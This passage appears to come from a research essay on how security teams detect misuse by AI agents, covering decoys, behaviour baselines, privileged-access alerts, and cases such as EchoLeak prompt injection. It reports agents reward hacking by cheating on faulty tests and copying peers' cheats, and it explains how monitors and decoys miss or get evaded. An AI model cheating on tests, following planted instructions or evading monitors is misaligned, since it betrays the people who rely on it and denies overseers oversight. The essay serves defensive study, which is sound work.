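Intezer did not confirm any attack by an organization's own agent. The real attacks were mostly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, such as one about payment for a supposed contract with Anthropic. Alerts about agents stealing credentials or running mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, turned out to come from legitimate development work or misfiring rules.

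This is good evidence about the alerts SOCs receive today. When a coding agent sets off an alarming rule, the analyst should start by strongly presuming that the agent was doing its job. The finding also counts against the more dramatic warnings about agents as insider threats, at least as descriptions of what companies were catching by mid-2026.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. For 73,000 alerts, that puts the upper limit on the rate of such attacks at about 0.004%, or one in 24,000.

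But these alerts were not independent. One agent can set off the same rule hundreds of times, as the file-unpacking case suggests. If all 73,000 came from, say, 500 separate situations, the limit would be 0.6%, about 150 times as high. Some of the AI-related alerts, including the phishing emails, did not involve an organization's own agent, so there were fewer relevant trials.

A larger problem is that Intezer could count only misuse that raised an alert. When the accounts-payable agent follows a planted instruction with its ordinary tools, there may be no alert to classify. Axelsson noted that an event that raises no alarm is almost certainly innocent, however bad the detector, because nearly all events are innocent. A SOC would therefore see no alerts about its agents whether misuse was absent or just rare and undetected.

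The labels depend on judgment too. In one case, the coding tool Cursor copied the memory of a running process by a method that attackers use to steal passwords. Intezer thought Cursor was probably debugging something. That is plausible, but a hijacked agent could have left much the same records.

Intezer also has a commercial interest in the result. Its product is attractive if people have too many alerts to read and software can safely close most of them, and the study supports both points. In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, published in February, Intezer's product marketing manager, Schonberg (2026), used another 25 million alerts to argue that SOCs ignore too much. He wrote that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun as alerts labeled low-severity or informational, which a typical company might never investigate. The two positions are consistent if software investigates every alert,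 which is what Intezer sells. Still, a security company usually has more to gain from finding attacks than from finding none, which makes the zero somewhat easier to believe.

### The price of a quieter rule

Intezer advises SOCs to start by tuning the noisiest old rules, but this can weaken a rule that still works well for everyone except agents. Suppose, for the illustrative rule, that agents produce a tenth of the legitimate events and that the rule fires on other legitimate activity as rarely as before. For the overall false-alarm rate to reach 1%, it must fire on about 9% of the agents' legitimate events. Its likelihood ratio is then only about 10 for agents but still 900 for everyone else.

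Excluding agents from the rule removes nine tenths of the alerts and leaves a ratio of 900 for the rest. This is a large gain, and a SOC manager with exhausted analysts would be right to want it. But the rule now catches no misuse by agents, whether an agent follows a planted instruction or decides to break a rule to finish its task.

Exclusions also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Contributors were no more likely to withdraw an exclusion if it weakened the collection's only rule for an attack technique. Somebody has the job of quieting a noisy rule, but nobody has to check years later whether the reason for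 the exclusion still applies.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also found that, among exclusions based on a program's location or name, an attacker without special rights could satisfy 64.1% just by choosing a suitable file name. SigmaHQ is not a SOC, so the figures may differ inside a company, where the people who write exclusions also know the systems. Better wording wouldn't fix an exclusion for an AI agent, though, because an attacker who plants an instruction gets the approved agent to act for him.

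The SOC also has to recognize agent activity before it can exclude it. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. In their small test on one Windows computer, two rules based only on behavior flagged every twin. Their detector, which also checked which service a program contacted, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs, although it detected an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. Checking the service helps a SOC find its agents, but it doesn't show whether an agent has been hijacked, because honest and hijacked agents contact the same AI service.

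A SOC could instead keep the rule and act only when a second signal also fires. If the two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two rules with a ratio of 90 each give 8,100. At the illustrative base rate, about 7.5% of such pairs would be real, compared with 0.09% of single alerts. But signals from honest agents are often not independent. A coding agent that shuts down a browser and then reads its stored passwords, as one did in Sophos' telemetry, sets off two rules during one harmless task.

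Intezer's other suggestion is more promising. Intezer recommends running agents in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, with restricted access to credentials. Isolation limits the damage and helps analysts tell an agent's actions from its user's. It could also restore some of the rule's value, because an honest agent that has everything it needs inside the virtual machine has less reason to look for passwords.

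### Decoys

Decoys, which are fake assets that the SOC plants and watches, take this idea further. One example is a fake credential, such as a password that opens nothing, known as a honeytoken or canary. No legitimate process should need a decoy, so the false-alarm rate should be close to zero, whatever else agents do.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one session in 100,000 is malicious and half of the malicious sessions touch the decoy. If only one honest session in 10 million touches it, the likelihood ratio is 5 million and about 98% of alerts are real. If exploring agents raise the honest rate to one in 100,000, the ratio falls to 50,000 and about a third of alerts are real, which is still excellent for a SOC. If the honest rate reaches one in 1,000, only 0.5% of alerts are real and the decoy is no better than an ordinary rule.

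Decoys have mostly worked in experiments with attacking agents. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarizes a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 21 AI models 174 short reconnaissance problems, some of them containing traps. The models attacked the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human attackers in an earlier study. Even when a model's reasoning showed that it had identified a trap, it still attacked 73% of the time. However, these were written problems, and marking a line of text for attack carries less risk for the attacker than acting inside a real network.

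In June 2026, Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran a more realistic test of ten models, with 951 attack runs in an Amazon cloud environment. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% touched a decoy before their first critical action. The median warning time was eight minutes, according to Tracebit's summary.

Attackers may learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognize and skip honeypots, which are whole decoy systems. Tracebit concedes that AI can process enough data to spot a decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings or that nobody has opened for six months. Tracebit's October follow-up, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), reports that more capable models are already harder to deceive.

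The placement of decoys also matters. After the July 2026 intrusion, the defenders said they should have had decoys in place, and SANS, a security training organization, asserts that a fast, indiscriminate agent would trip one within the first hour. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) found that an agent can be selective. Ghifiardi put a fake backup file and a fake internal service near a web page that leaked a real key. In both sessions with decoys, a small model ignored them, read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests.

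Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one and ran 20 sessions with another small model, which he had told where to look. The model used the fake key in 19 sessions and never obtained the records. It also failed in all 20 comparison sessions, in which he removed the page instead. So closing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy helped by revealing who had attempted it.

Those experiments show that a well-placed decoy has a high catch rate. They provide much less evidence about how often honest agents touch decoys, which the likelihood ratio also depends on. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the leaking page, used the fake key instead of its own and lost its access. In another, a legitimate agent running a different model saw the fake key and left it alone. Two agents running on small models are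 too few to estimate a rate, but the first is a counterexample to the premise that only intruders touch decoys.

Tracebit has met the same problem among its customers. In its 2026 guide *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere it shouldn't?*, it writes that an organization's approved coding agents "will trip one eventually, and those alerts are noise". (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) Some researchers, including Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, also design bait specifically for language models. Bait that attracts a hostile agent may also attract an honest one, since both may run on the same model.

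Tracebit's answer is to label alerts from approved agents and to teach those agents to avoid decoys. As with any other exclusion, analysts who use the label to dismiss alerts could miss an attack, because a hijacked agent is still an approved one. If the teaching keeps uncompromised agents away from decoys but a planted instruction can override it, the remaining alerts are more likely to indicate a hijacking. But if a hijacked agent still avoids decoys, they won't detect it. Tracebit's benchmark tested only attackers, so it does not show which outcome is more likely.

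A SOC can reduce false alarms by choosing carefully what triggers an alert. Coding agents read whatever they can reach, so an alert triggered by reading a fake password will often be harmless. Alerts triggered by trying to log in with it should be much rarer. Ghifiardi's honest agent did try to log in with a fake credential, but nobody had given it that credential and it already had a valid one, so its owner would want to know even though there was no attacker. Ghifiardi recommends treating such alerts as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. His system blocked the agent for 15 minutes.

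A fake password for an approver's account, left in an old email, would be a good trap if the accounts-payable agent went looking for a way to approve its own invoice. A fake supplier in the database might catch a thief who copied every record, provided the agent never has to read the whole list for its own work. But if the agent is following a planted instruction to change a real supplier's bank details, it has no reason to touch either decoy.

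## Does misuse depart from habit? Behavior baselines

When the accounts-payable agent follows a planted instruction, it may not trigger a technique rule or touch a decoy. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) could still catch the misuse if, as Denning assumed, it moves the account's activity measurably away from its baseline.

A behavior baseline can reveal misuse only if the misuse changes something that the software records, and the change is large compared with the account's ordinary variation. Such a change is easy to spot when a clerk does much the same work every day. An agent's work may or may not be that regular, depending on its job.

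### How UEBA arrives at a score

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, includes UEBA software that collects records of logins, account changes, cloud operations and programs started on Windows computers. It extracts features from each record, such as the action, application, country and device, which it can compare over time.

It then compares each feature with the user's past. Microsoft lists a different period of history for each comparison, including these:

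| Comparison | Days of history |
|---|---|
| Whether the user has performed this action or opened this resource before | 180 |
| Whether the user has connected from this country before | 90 |
| Whether the user has connected from this device, browser or internet provider before | 30 |
| Whether the action is uncommon for the user | 10 |
| Whether the user is performing a burst of similar operations | 7 |
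| Whether the user has deleted an unusual number of devices | 5 |

Sentinel recalculates the baseline each time it uses one, so these periods move forward over time. An uncommon action can therefore become common in about ten days if the account keeps performing it.

The software also compares users with their peers and with the whole organization. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user, based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. Small groups count for more, because two people on a six-person payments team probably have more in common than two people on an all-staff mailing list. If the clerk opens a tax archive for the first time, this looks less unusual if her closest peers open it every quarter.

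The result is a priority score from 0 to 10, with the highest scores for activity that is least likely given the history of the user and her peers. An analyst can also see the comparisons behind the score, for example that neither the clerk nor any of her peers had ever logged in from that country.

Sentinel has a separate set of anomaly rules that train a statistical or machine-learning model on a fixed period of data, typically 7 to 21 days, according to Microsoft's *anomalies reference*. One trains on 21 days of cloud operations and flags users who perform unusual sequences of them. In March 2026, Microsoft discontinued two anomaly rules that looked for machine-generated domain names because the results were poor.

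Some of this design assumes the user is an employee. Sentinel estimates an account's "blast radius", the damage someone could do by taking it over, partly from the user's position in the organization chart. It cannot calculate this for a user with no manager on record, and an agent may not have one. Other parts apply more easily to agents. One Sentinel rule already checks for unusual logins by service principals and managed identities, Microsoft's names for machine identities.

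### Strong results on an invented company

Researchers have long had doubts about this kind of detection. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone outside the laboratory used machine learning to find unusual network activity, despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. They added that errors have serious consequences, good training data is scarce and normal traffic varies enormously. Even when a system correctly flags unusual activity, an analyst must still work out whether it is hostile, a problem they called the semantic gap. They advised researchers to choose a narrow task and understand the system they were watching, rather than abandon the method.

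The main obstacle to research on insider threats has been a lack of data, since companies rarely publish records of what their employees do. Many studies therefore use the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University generated by computer. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes the popular version 4.2, which covers 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months. Seventy of them are malicious and together perform 7,323 malicious acts.

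*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a detector that caught 81.4% of the insiders in this version of CERT (its recall). Of the people it accused, 57.6% were guilty (its precision). With 70 insiders, that means it caught 57 and accused 42 innocent employees. It raised about 6 false alarms a day, down from about 80 for a simpler version of the detector. Another method in the comparison raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but caught almost no insiders. The study wrongly treats CERT as data from a real company.

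Other work on CERT reports higher figures, but some common measures can overstate a detector's usefulness. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that many studies rely on recall or ROC-AUC. When misuse is rare, both can be very high even when a detector overwhelms analysts with false alarms.

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors that do well on CERT also do well on other data. They had language models play the 20 employees of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, some of whom carried out attacks, and recorded their activity. They trained four published detectors on CERT. On CERT, the detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. On the simulated organizations, the same detectors scored between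 0.46 and 0.47, and three of the four flagged everything.

Part of the explanation is that CERT is unrealistic. Yu and colleagues asked five experts to rate the realism of log entries on a scale of 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while a dataset of real students' activity in a security competition averaged 4.25. The experts complained that CERT's emails and files were mostly random words, although its daily pattern of activity looked normal. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that CERT predates the chat threads, work tickets and code reviews that fill a modern company's records.

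Both critiques come from researchers who were introducing a rival dataset and who gain if CERT looks bad, and the employees in Yu and colleagues' dataset were simulated by language models. At least one detector also did not do badly on data from other companies. This neural network, trained on any one of the three simulated companies, still scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on the other two and on CERT. Still, a SOC has no reason to expect that a detector with an excellent score on CERT will work on its own staff.

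The strongest evidence for baselines comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system Google has used against insider threats since 2018. The system focuses more on whether an employee has a plausible reason to open a particular resource than on how much she opens. One neural network summarizes the employee's role, team, projects and meetings, and others summarize the resource based on who has used it before. Training places the two summaries close together for real accesses and far apart for artificially mismatched pairs, so the distance between them serves as the anomaly score.

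Google tested the system by mixing simulated attacks into real activity. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-alarm rate as low as 0.0003%. At 10 million events a day, that is 30 false alarms, compared with 100,000 at the 1% rate they often found in the literature. They accept missing more attacks to keep false alarms this low. They also suspect that CERT makes detectors look better than they are because its harmless employees behave predictably.

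Google has more than 100,000 employees, rich records of who works with whom, and engineers to build a system around them. Few SOCs have all of these. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audited research detectors that look for attacks in records linking programs, files and connections. On one set of endpoint data, a detector called ThreaTrace averaged 48 true detections and about 152,600 false ones. Another, Kairos, averaged 22 false alarms but detected nothing. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) still describes much the same problems as Sommer and Paxson did: normal behavior shifts, a model trained at one company rarely works well at another, and analysts receive more false alarms than they can review.

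So SOCs were already relying on an unreliable method before they had any agents to monitor. Facade shows that the method can work, at least for people, when the software has enough context about each action.

### How much the agent's work varies

A simple baseline can be written as an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average. The z-score of a new day is the number of standard deviations between its count and the average:

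z = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that somebody steals 5,000 supplier records through an account that also does an average day's work, and that the SOC investigates any score above 3. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Clerk | General-purpose agent | Narrow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average records read per day | 40 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 2,500 | 20 |
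| Score if someone steals 5,000 records | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| Score if someone steals 100 records | 10 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Largest theft that does not raise an alert | 30 | 7,500 | 60 |

The theft is obvious on the clerk's account but invisible on the general-purpose agent's, because that agent's workload varies from answering a few questions on some days to reconciling a year of accounts on others. High volume alone does not hide the theft, since the narrow agent reads ten times as many records as the clerk and is almost as easy to watch.

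A thief could use any of these accounts to take 5,000 records without crossing the alert threshold, but he would need 167 days with the clerk's account, 84 with the narrow agent's and less than one with the general-purpose agent's.

Lowering the threshold to 2 standard deviations would not help much. The theft would only just reach it, and if daily counts follow a bell curve, an ordinary day would exceed it about 2.3% of the time. A company with 200 such agents would then get four or five false alarms a day from this one feature.

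Knowing the agent's task would make the theft much easier to detect. Suppose the general-purpose agent's variation comes from two kinds of day. On half of its days it reconciles accounts and reads about 6,500 records, and on the rest it answers questions and reads about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 200 in each case. Together, the days still average 4,000 records with a standard deviation of about 2,500, but the theft scores 25 against the baseline for the right kind of day. This applies Facade's idea to an agent, and it works only if the SOC knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. It also fails if a planted instruction can change the task label as well as the task.

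Counting records will not reveal the redirected payment, however regular the agent's behavior is, because none of the counts change. A SOC that counts changes to suppliers' bank accounts is unlikely to catch it either, because suppliers do change banks. If the agent handles an average of two such changes a day, with a standard deviation of 1.4, one more is only 0.7 standard deviations above average.

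### Agents that are new or have just changed

A baseline needs history, and some agents are deleted before they have any. Sentinel treats an account as new for its first 30 days and uses up to 180 days of history for some comparisons. The accounts-payable agent may keep its account for years, but a company can also create an agent for a single job and delete it an hour later. Everything such an agent does is new for its account, so the SOC must either handle alerts from every such agent or ignore first-time actions by new accounts and leave these agents without baseline monitoring.

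If a company creates a new agent for every batch of invoices, the SOC can build one baseline for the job and compare each new agent with all the earlier ones, instead of learning each agent's habits separately. A manager likewise knows roughly what a new clerk should be doing on her first morning. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade can score users and resources that were absent from its training data, because it relies on facts about them rather than a long personal history.

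That reply seems largely right. Agents' short lives are mainly a bookkeeping problem, as long as the records show which job each agent belonged to. The pooled baseline will be somewhat looser than one for a single agent, because it includes differences between batches.

Changes to a long-lived agent are harder to handle. Yu and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions for simulating a technology company, and the resulting records differed widely. OpenAI's model produced 6,627 events and 2,829 internal messages, while Google's produced 4,522 events but only 349 messages. The simulated employees in DeepSeek's version often worked late into the evening, apparently because they got stuck revising documents they could not agree on. A SOC that had learned its baseline from one of these models would have found the others' behavior very strange.

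A change as small as one added sentence can also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they joined a team with an empty record of past work, compared with 30 of 68 that worked alone and were given an extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The groups differed in more than that sentence, but working alone doesn't explain the result, since only 7% of lone agents cheated in another of his experiments.

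Employees also change their behavior when they get promoted, move to other teams or come back from leave, and UEBA handles this by updating its baselines. Nobody announces when a clerk starts to do her job differently, but a company usually decides when to change an agent's model or instructions and can tell the SOC in advance.

Behavior baselines are less useful when an agent changes often. If a company changes its agent every 30 days and the monitoring software needs 21 days to learn the new behavior, the baseline is reliable for only nine days of each cycle. During the other 21, analysts have to put up with false alarms or turn the alerts off. It would be better to run the new version on a few weeks of recorded work before releasing it, so that the baseline is ready on the first day. This is fairly easy to do with an agent, though impossible with a human employee. However, the recorded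 work may not include whatever makes the new version behave badly.

### Learning bad habits as normal

UEBA learns from past activity on the assumption that nearly all of it was legitimate. Kantchelian and colleagues state this assumption for Facade, whose training treats the overwhelming majority of events at Google as harmless. This is reasonable for a large human workforce, because a few thieves in the data will hardly affect what the software learns about everyone else.

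The assumption that misuse departs from habit is less safe for an agent that pursues its task by forbidden means, because the agent may do so from its first day. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has split three invoices a week ever since the company switched it on. The baseline will then include the split invoices, and the software will flag nothing unusual unless the agent stops splitting them. Such behavior can be common at the outset. In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents in teams whose instructions included the sentence about acceptance cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy.

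UEBA detects changes in behavior, so it cannot find an agent that has always broken the rules. Denning's premise fails completely for that agent because misuse is its habit. A defender of UEBA could answer that finding long-standing faults is somebody else's job. That is a fair defense where hijacking and theft are concerned, since these will usually change the agent's behavior even if its baseline contains some bad habits.

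The same can happen more slowly after the learning period. If the agent obeys a poisoned invoice at every restart, an analyst who overlooks the first week of alerts may not get many more, because Sentinel uses a ten-day period for uncommon actions.

Companies can reduce the problem by checking activity from the learning period against policy before using it as a baseline. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of its transactions, a reviewer who reads 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. She still has to recognize it. With a split invoice, for example, she has to notice that two $7,000 payments belong together.

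### When peers fail together

Comparing an agent with its peers could make up for some of these weaknesses. If one agent has split invoices from the start and 19 similar agents have not, the difference will show. This only helps if peers tend to fail independently, so that most of the group is still behaving well when one goes wrong.

Facade removes events from its alerts when several employees with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That is sensible for people, the only identities Facade covers, but extending the filter to agents would be risky. Twenty copies of the accounts-payable agent run on the same model with the same instructions, so a single poisoned document in a shared folder could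 redirect them all.

Comparing agents with their peers can fail when misuse is common. Suppose one of the 20 agents splits 30 invoices in a month and the rest split none. The group's average is 1.5 and its standard deviation is about 6.5, so the offender is 4.4 standard deviations above the average and triggers an alert. If ten of the agents each split 30, the average and standard deviation both rise to 15. Each offender is then only one standard deviation above the average and each honest agent is one below, so the software can't identify which half is misbehaving.

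Agents may also fail together because they influence one another. In one of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem for several rounds and could read its six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated every time. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

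Agents were more likely to copy a teammate's cheat if it had been approved. In smaller teams, 94% of agents cheated after a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

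Nobody has shown that cheating spreads this way among agents that process invoices. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. All of the networks used the same OpenAI model. The spread also depended on the problem. On a second one, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in his experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible to it.

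Human peers are not fully independent either. They copy each other's shortcuts, and a whole sales team may share a password. But it would be unusual for nearly half of an employee's colleagues to adopt a forbidden method soon after seeing it once, and people don't all change their behavior overnight because of a software update.

A SOC can detect misuse shared across a peer group by comparing the whole group with its own past. If ten of 20 agents start splitting invoices in the same week, the group's total of split invoices jumps even though no agent stands out from the others. Including agents that run on different models would make the group's members more independent of one another, but it is less practical. Yu and colleagues' records suggest that different models behave quite differently even when nothing is wrong, so a mixed group would have a larger standard deviation and hide more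 misuse. An analyst who confirms misuse by one agent should also check the agents that have read its work, since their behavior is no longer independent evidence of what is normal.

### Anomaly detection on agents' own records

Ordinary UEBA works mostly from logins and counts of activity. Agents can leave richer records, including each tool call, its arguments and the response. If a baseline can use that content, it might catch a redirected payment that leaves every count unchanged.

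Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the content of tool calls helps in detecting attacks. His main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with the inputs to the agent's tools, the outputs or both. He trained detectors on some tasks, tested them on others, and measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

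A detector that used only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the responses were, scored 0.64. A version that learned from normal sessions alone, the closest method tested to a learned baseline, scored 0.51. The best detector used the text of the arguments and responses and scored 0.975. The attackers in this dataset had mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs rather than which tools the agent used, so the metadata contained little evidence of the attacks.

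The best detector caught 92.7% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64.3% and raised false alarms on 27.4% of normal sessions. An attack was therefore about 13 times as likely as a normal session to raise an alarm on the first dataset, and about 2.3 times as likely on the second. When attacks are rare, almost all alarms are false in both cases, and a company with 1,000 agent sessions a day would have 71 to 274 false alarms to read each day.

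Zavrak reports that when the attacker changed only a tool's input, such as by swapping one file path for another, a detector caught just 21 of 57 cases. The redirected payment involves a similarly small change, since only the account number differs from a normal payment.

Most of these detectors learned from labeled examples of attacks, so even the good results show only that some attacks resemble other attacks, not that misuse departs from an agent's habits. Zavrak also acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned to recognize one language model's style, because all of the attacks in the main dataset came from a single model while the normal sessions came from eight.

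The earlier results Zavrak summarizes are just as mixed. One system had a reported false-alarm rate of 66.7% on normal activity. Another identified poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs access to the language model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually lacks.

Security vendors have started to offer "agent behavior analytics", which is UEBA applied to AI agents instead of users. This may well work for the narrow agent in the z-score example. Showing that it works for a general-purpose agent would take a good deal of evidence, which a list of the behaviors a product monitors doesn't provide. For instance, Microsoft's description of its rule for service principals and managed identities lists the data sources but gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

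A buyer should also ask how the vendor produced any figures it gives. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both training and testing, the AUROC of his metadata detector rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned to recognize the tasks rather than the attacks. A demonstration in which an agent repeats familiar work could inflate a product's results in the same way. A fairer trial would include tasks the product has never encountered and a change of model halfway through.

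What a vendor counts as an anomaly also matters. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, distinguishes detectors that look for failed runs, those that look for safety risks, and those that look for both. A product that detects only crashes and loops is useful to the engineers who run the agent, but it would not flag an agent that sends a month's payments to a criminal, because that run finishes without an error.

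No product can build a baseline for an agent it has not detected. In Canale and Soulis's test, the rules based only on behavior missed an agent running on a local model and another operating a web browser.

### Where an agent is easier to watch than a person

Baselines work best against a thief with a stolen token, because he changes things unrelated to the agent's workload, such as where it connects from. An employee travels, works from home and buys a new phone, but the accounts-payable agent has connected from one server, through one provider, since the company installed it. Even if the number of records it reads varies widely from day to day, its location hardly varies, so a login from any other machine deserves an analyst's attention.

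That advantage disappears if the agent works through an employee's account, because its steady pattern then mixes with the employee's. It also shrinks if the company moves its agents freely among rented servers, or if the thief operates from the agent's own server. In most other cases, Denning's premise holds better for an agent's logins than for a person's.

The assumption that misuse departs from habit has weakened for what the agent does after logging in, by an amount that depends on the agent's job. If a company splits a general-purpose agent into several narrow ones, each with its own account, UEBA has more consistent behavior to learn from. But the redirected payment would still look much like every other payment, and the invoices that the agent has always split would still look normal.

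## Does privilege mark the risky actions? Privileged-access alerts

If an agent's work varies too much for a useful baseline, a SOC can look for dangerous actions instead of unusual ones. Most SOCs already do this to some extent by watching privileged access most closely. An administrator who can reset anyone's password could do more damage than a finance clerk, so analysts look at alerts about the administrator first.

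Privileged-access alerts depend on three premises: that privileged access is rare enough for people to check, that someone with the authority to request each use did so, and that serious harm requires privileged access.

### How companies manage and watch privilege

An IT administrator usually has one account for email and a separate one for administration, so a malicious email attachment she opens does not run with an administrator's powers. Many companies also remove those powers when she isn't using them. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, an administrator can be "eligible" for a role without holding it. To activate the role, she may have to pass an extra login check, give a reason and wait for approval, and the role expires after a set time. For the most powerful roles, Microsoft recommends two levels of approval and a limit of eight hours. Some companies also record the session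 so a reviewer can see what she did.

These controls give the SOC clear events to watch for. Microsoft's guide to monitoring privileged accounts recommends alerts when an account receives a new privileged role, when an administrator logs in from a new device or outside her working hours, and when she activates a role at an unusual time. The guide also covers emergency accounts, which a company keeps in case its administrators lock themselves out. Nobody should otherwise use them, so every login justifies a high-priority alert, and these alerts, like those from decoys, include very few false alarms.

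Agents fit this system poorly. A company can assign a privileged role to a machine identity, but the steps for activating the role suit people. An agent can't confirm a login on a phone, so a company may well give it the role permanently. Asking an agent for a reason doesn't help much either. If the accounts-payable agent follows a planted instruction, it will say that the supplier has changed banks, the same reason it would give for a legitimate request. The eight-hour limit also suits a human pace. An agent that clears one invoice a minute would clear 480 before its role expired.

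### An outsider with no privileges

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, reported a flaw in Copilot to Microsoft. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

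The flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved, according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and that the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so the case is evidence of what an attacker could have done but not of how often such attacks happen.

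*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both records list the attacker as needing no privileges.

Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak a "full privilege escalation". The term fits from the attacker's side, since an outsider could obtain files that only an insider could read. But a SOC's privilege alerts respond to role changes and the use of powerful accounts. In this attack, nobody's role changed, and Copilot read only what its user had permission to read.

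Other telemetry might not have helped either. A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the AI provider's servers, so the theft might have left no trace on the user's computer or in the company's endpoint telemetry, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

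EchoLeak made Copilot a confused deputy, because Copilot acted for an outsider who had less authority than Copilot had. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that kept statistics about its use in a file in its own directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file in which the compiler should save debugging information, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

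Each check worked as designed. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a particular file.

His solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of the file's name. The customer could not do the same for the billing file because he had no capability for it.

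Language models make the problem harder. Tymshare's compiler treated the file name as a file name, but a language model receives both its user's request and a stranger's email as text and may follow instructions in either. Capabilities don't control which instructions an agent follows, but they can limit what it can do after following the wrong one. For example, the accounts-payable agent could be restricted to paying bank accounts on a verified list.

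### Tokens stolen from a chatbot

In August 2025, a thief used credentials from an AI chatbot to steal data from many companies. The chatbot, Drift, answers questions from visitors to a company's website. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password.

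Hackers broke into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and had access from March to June, The Record reports. Between about August 8 and August 18, the thief used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Several were security companies, including Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

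Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was another victim. Cloudflare (2025) later reconstructed the theft from its Salesforce logs.

| Time (UTC) | What the thief did |
|---|---|
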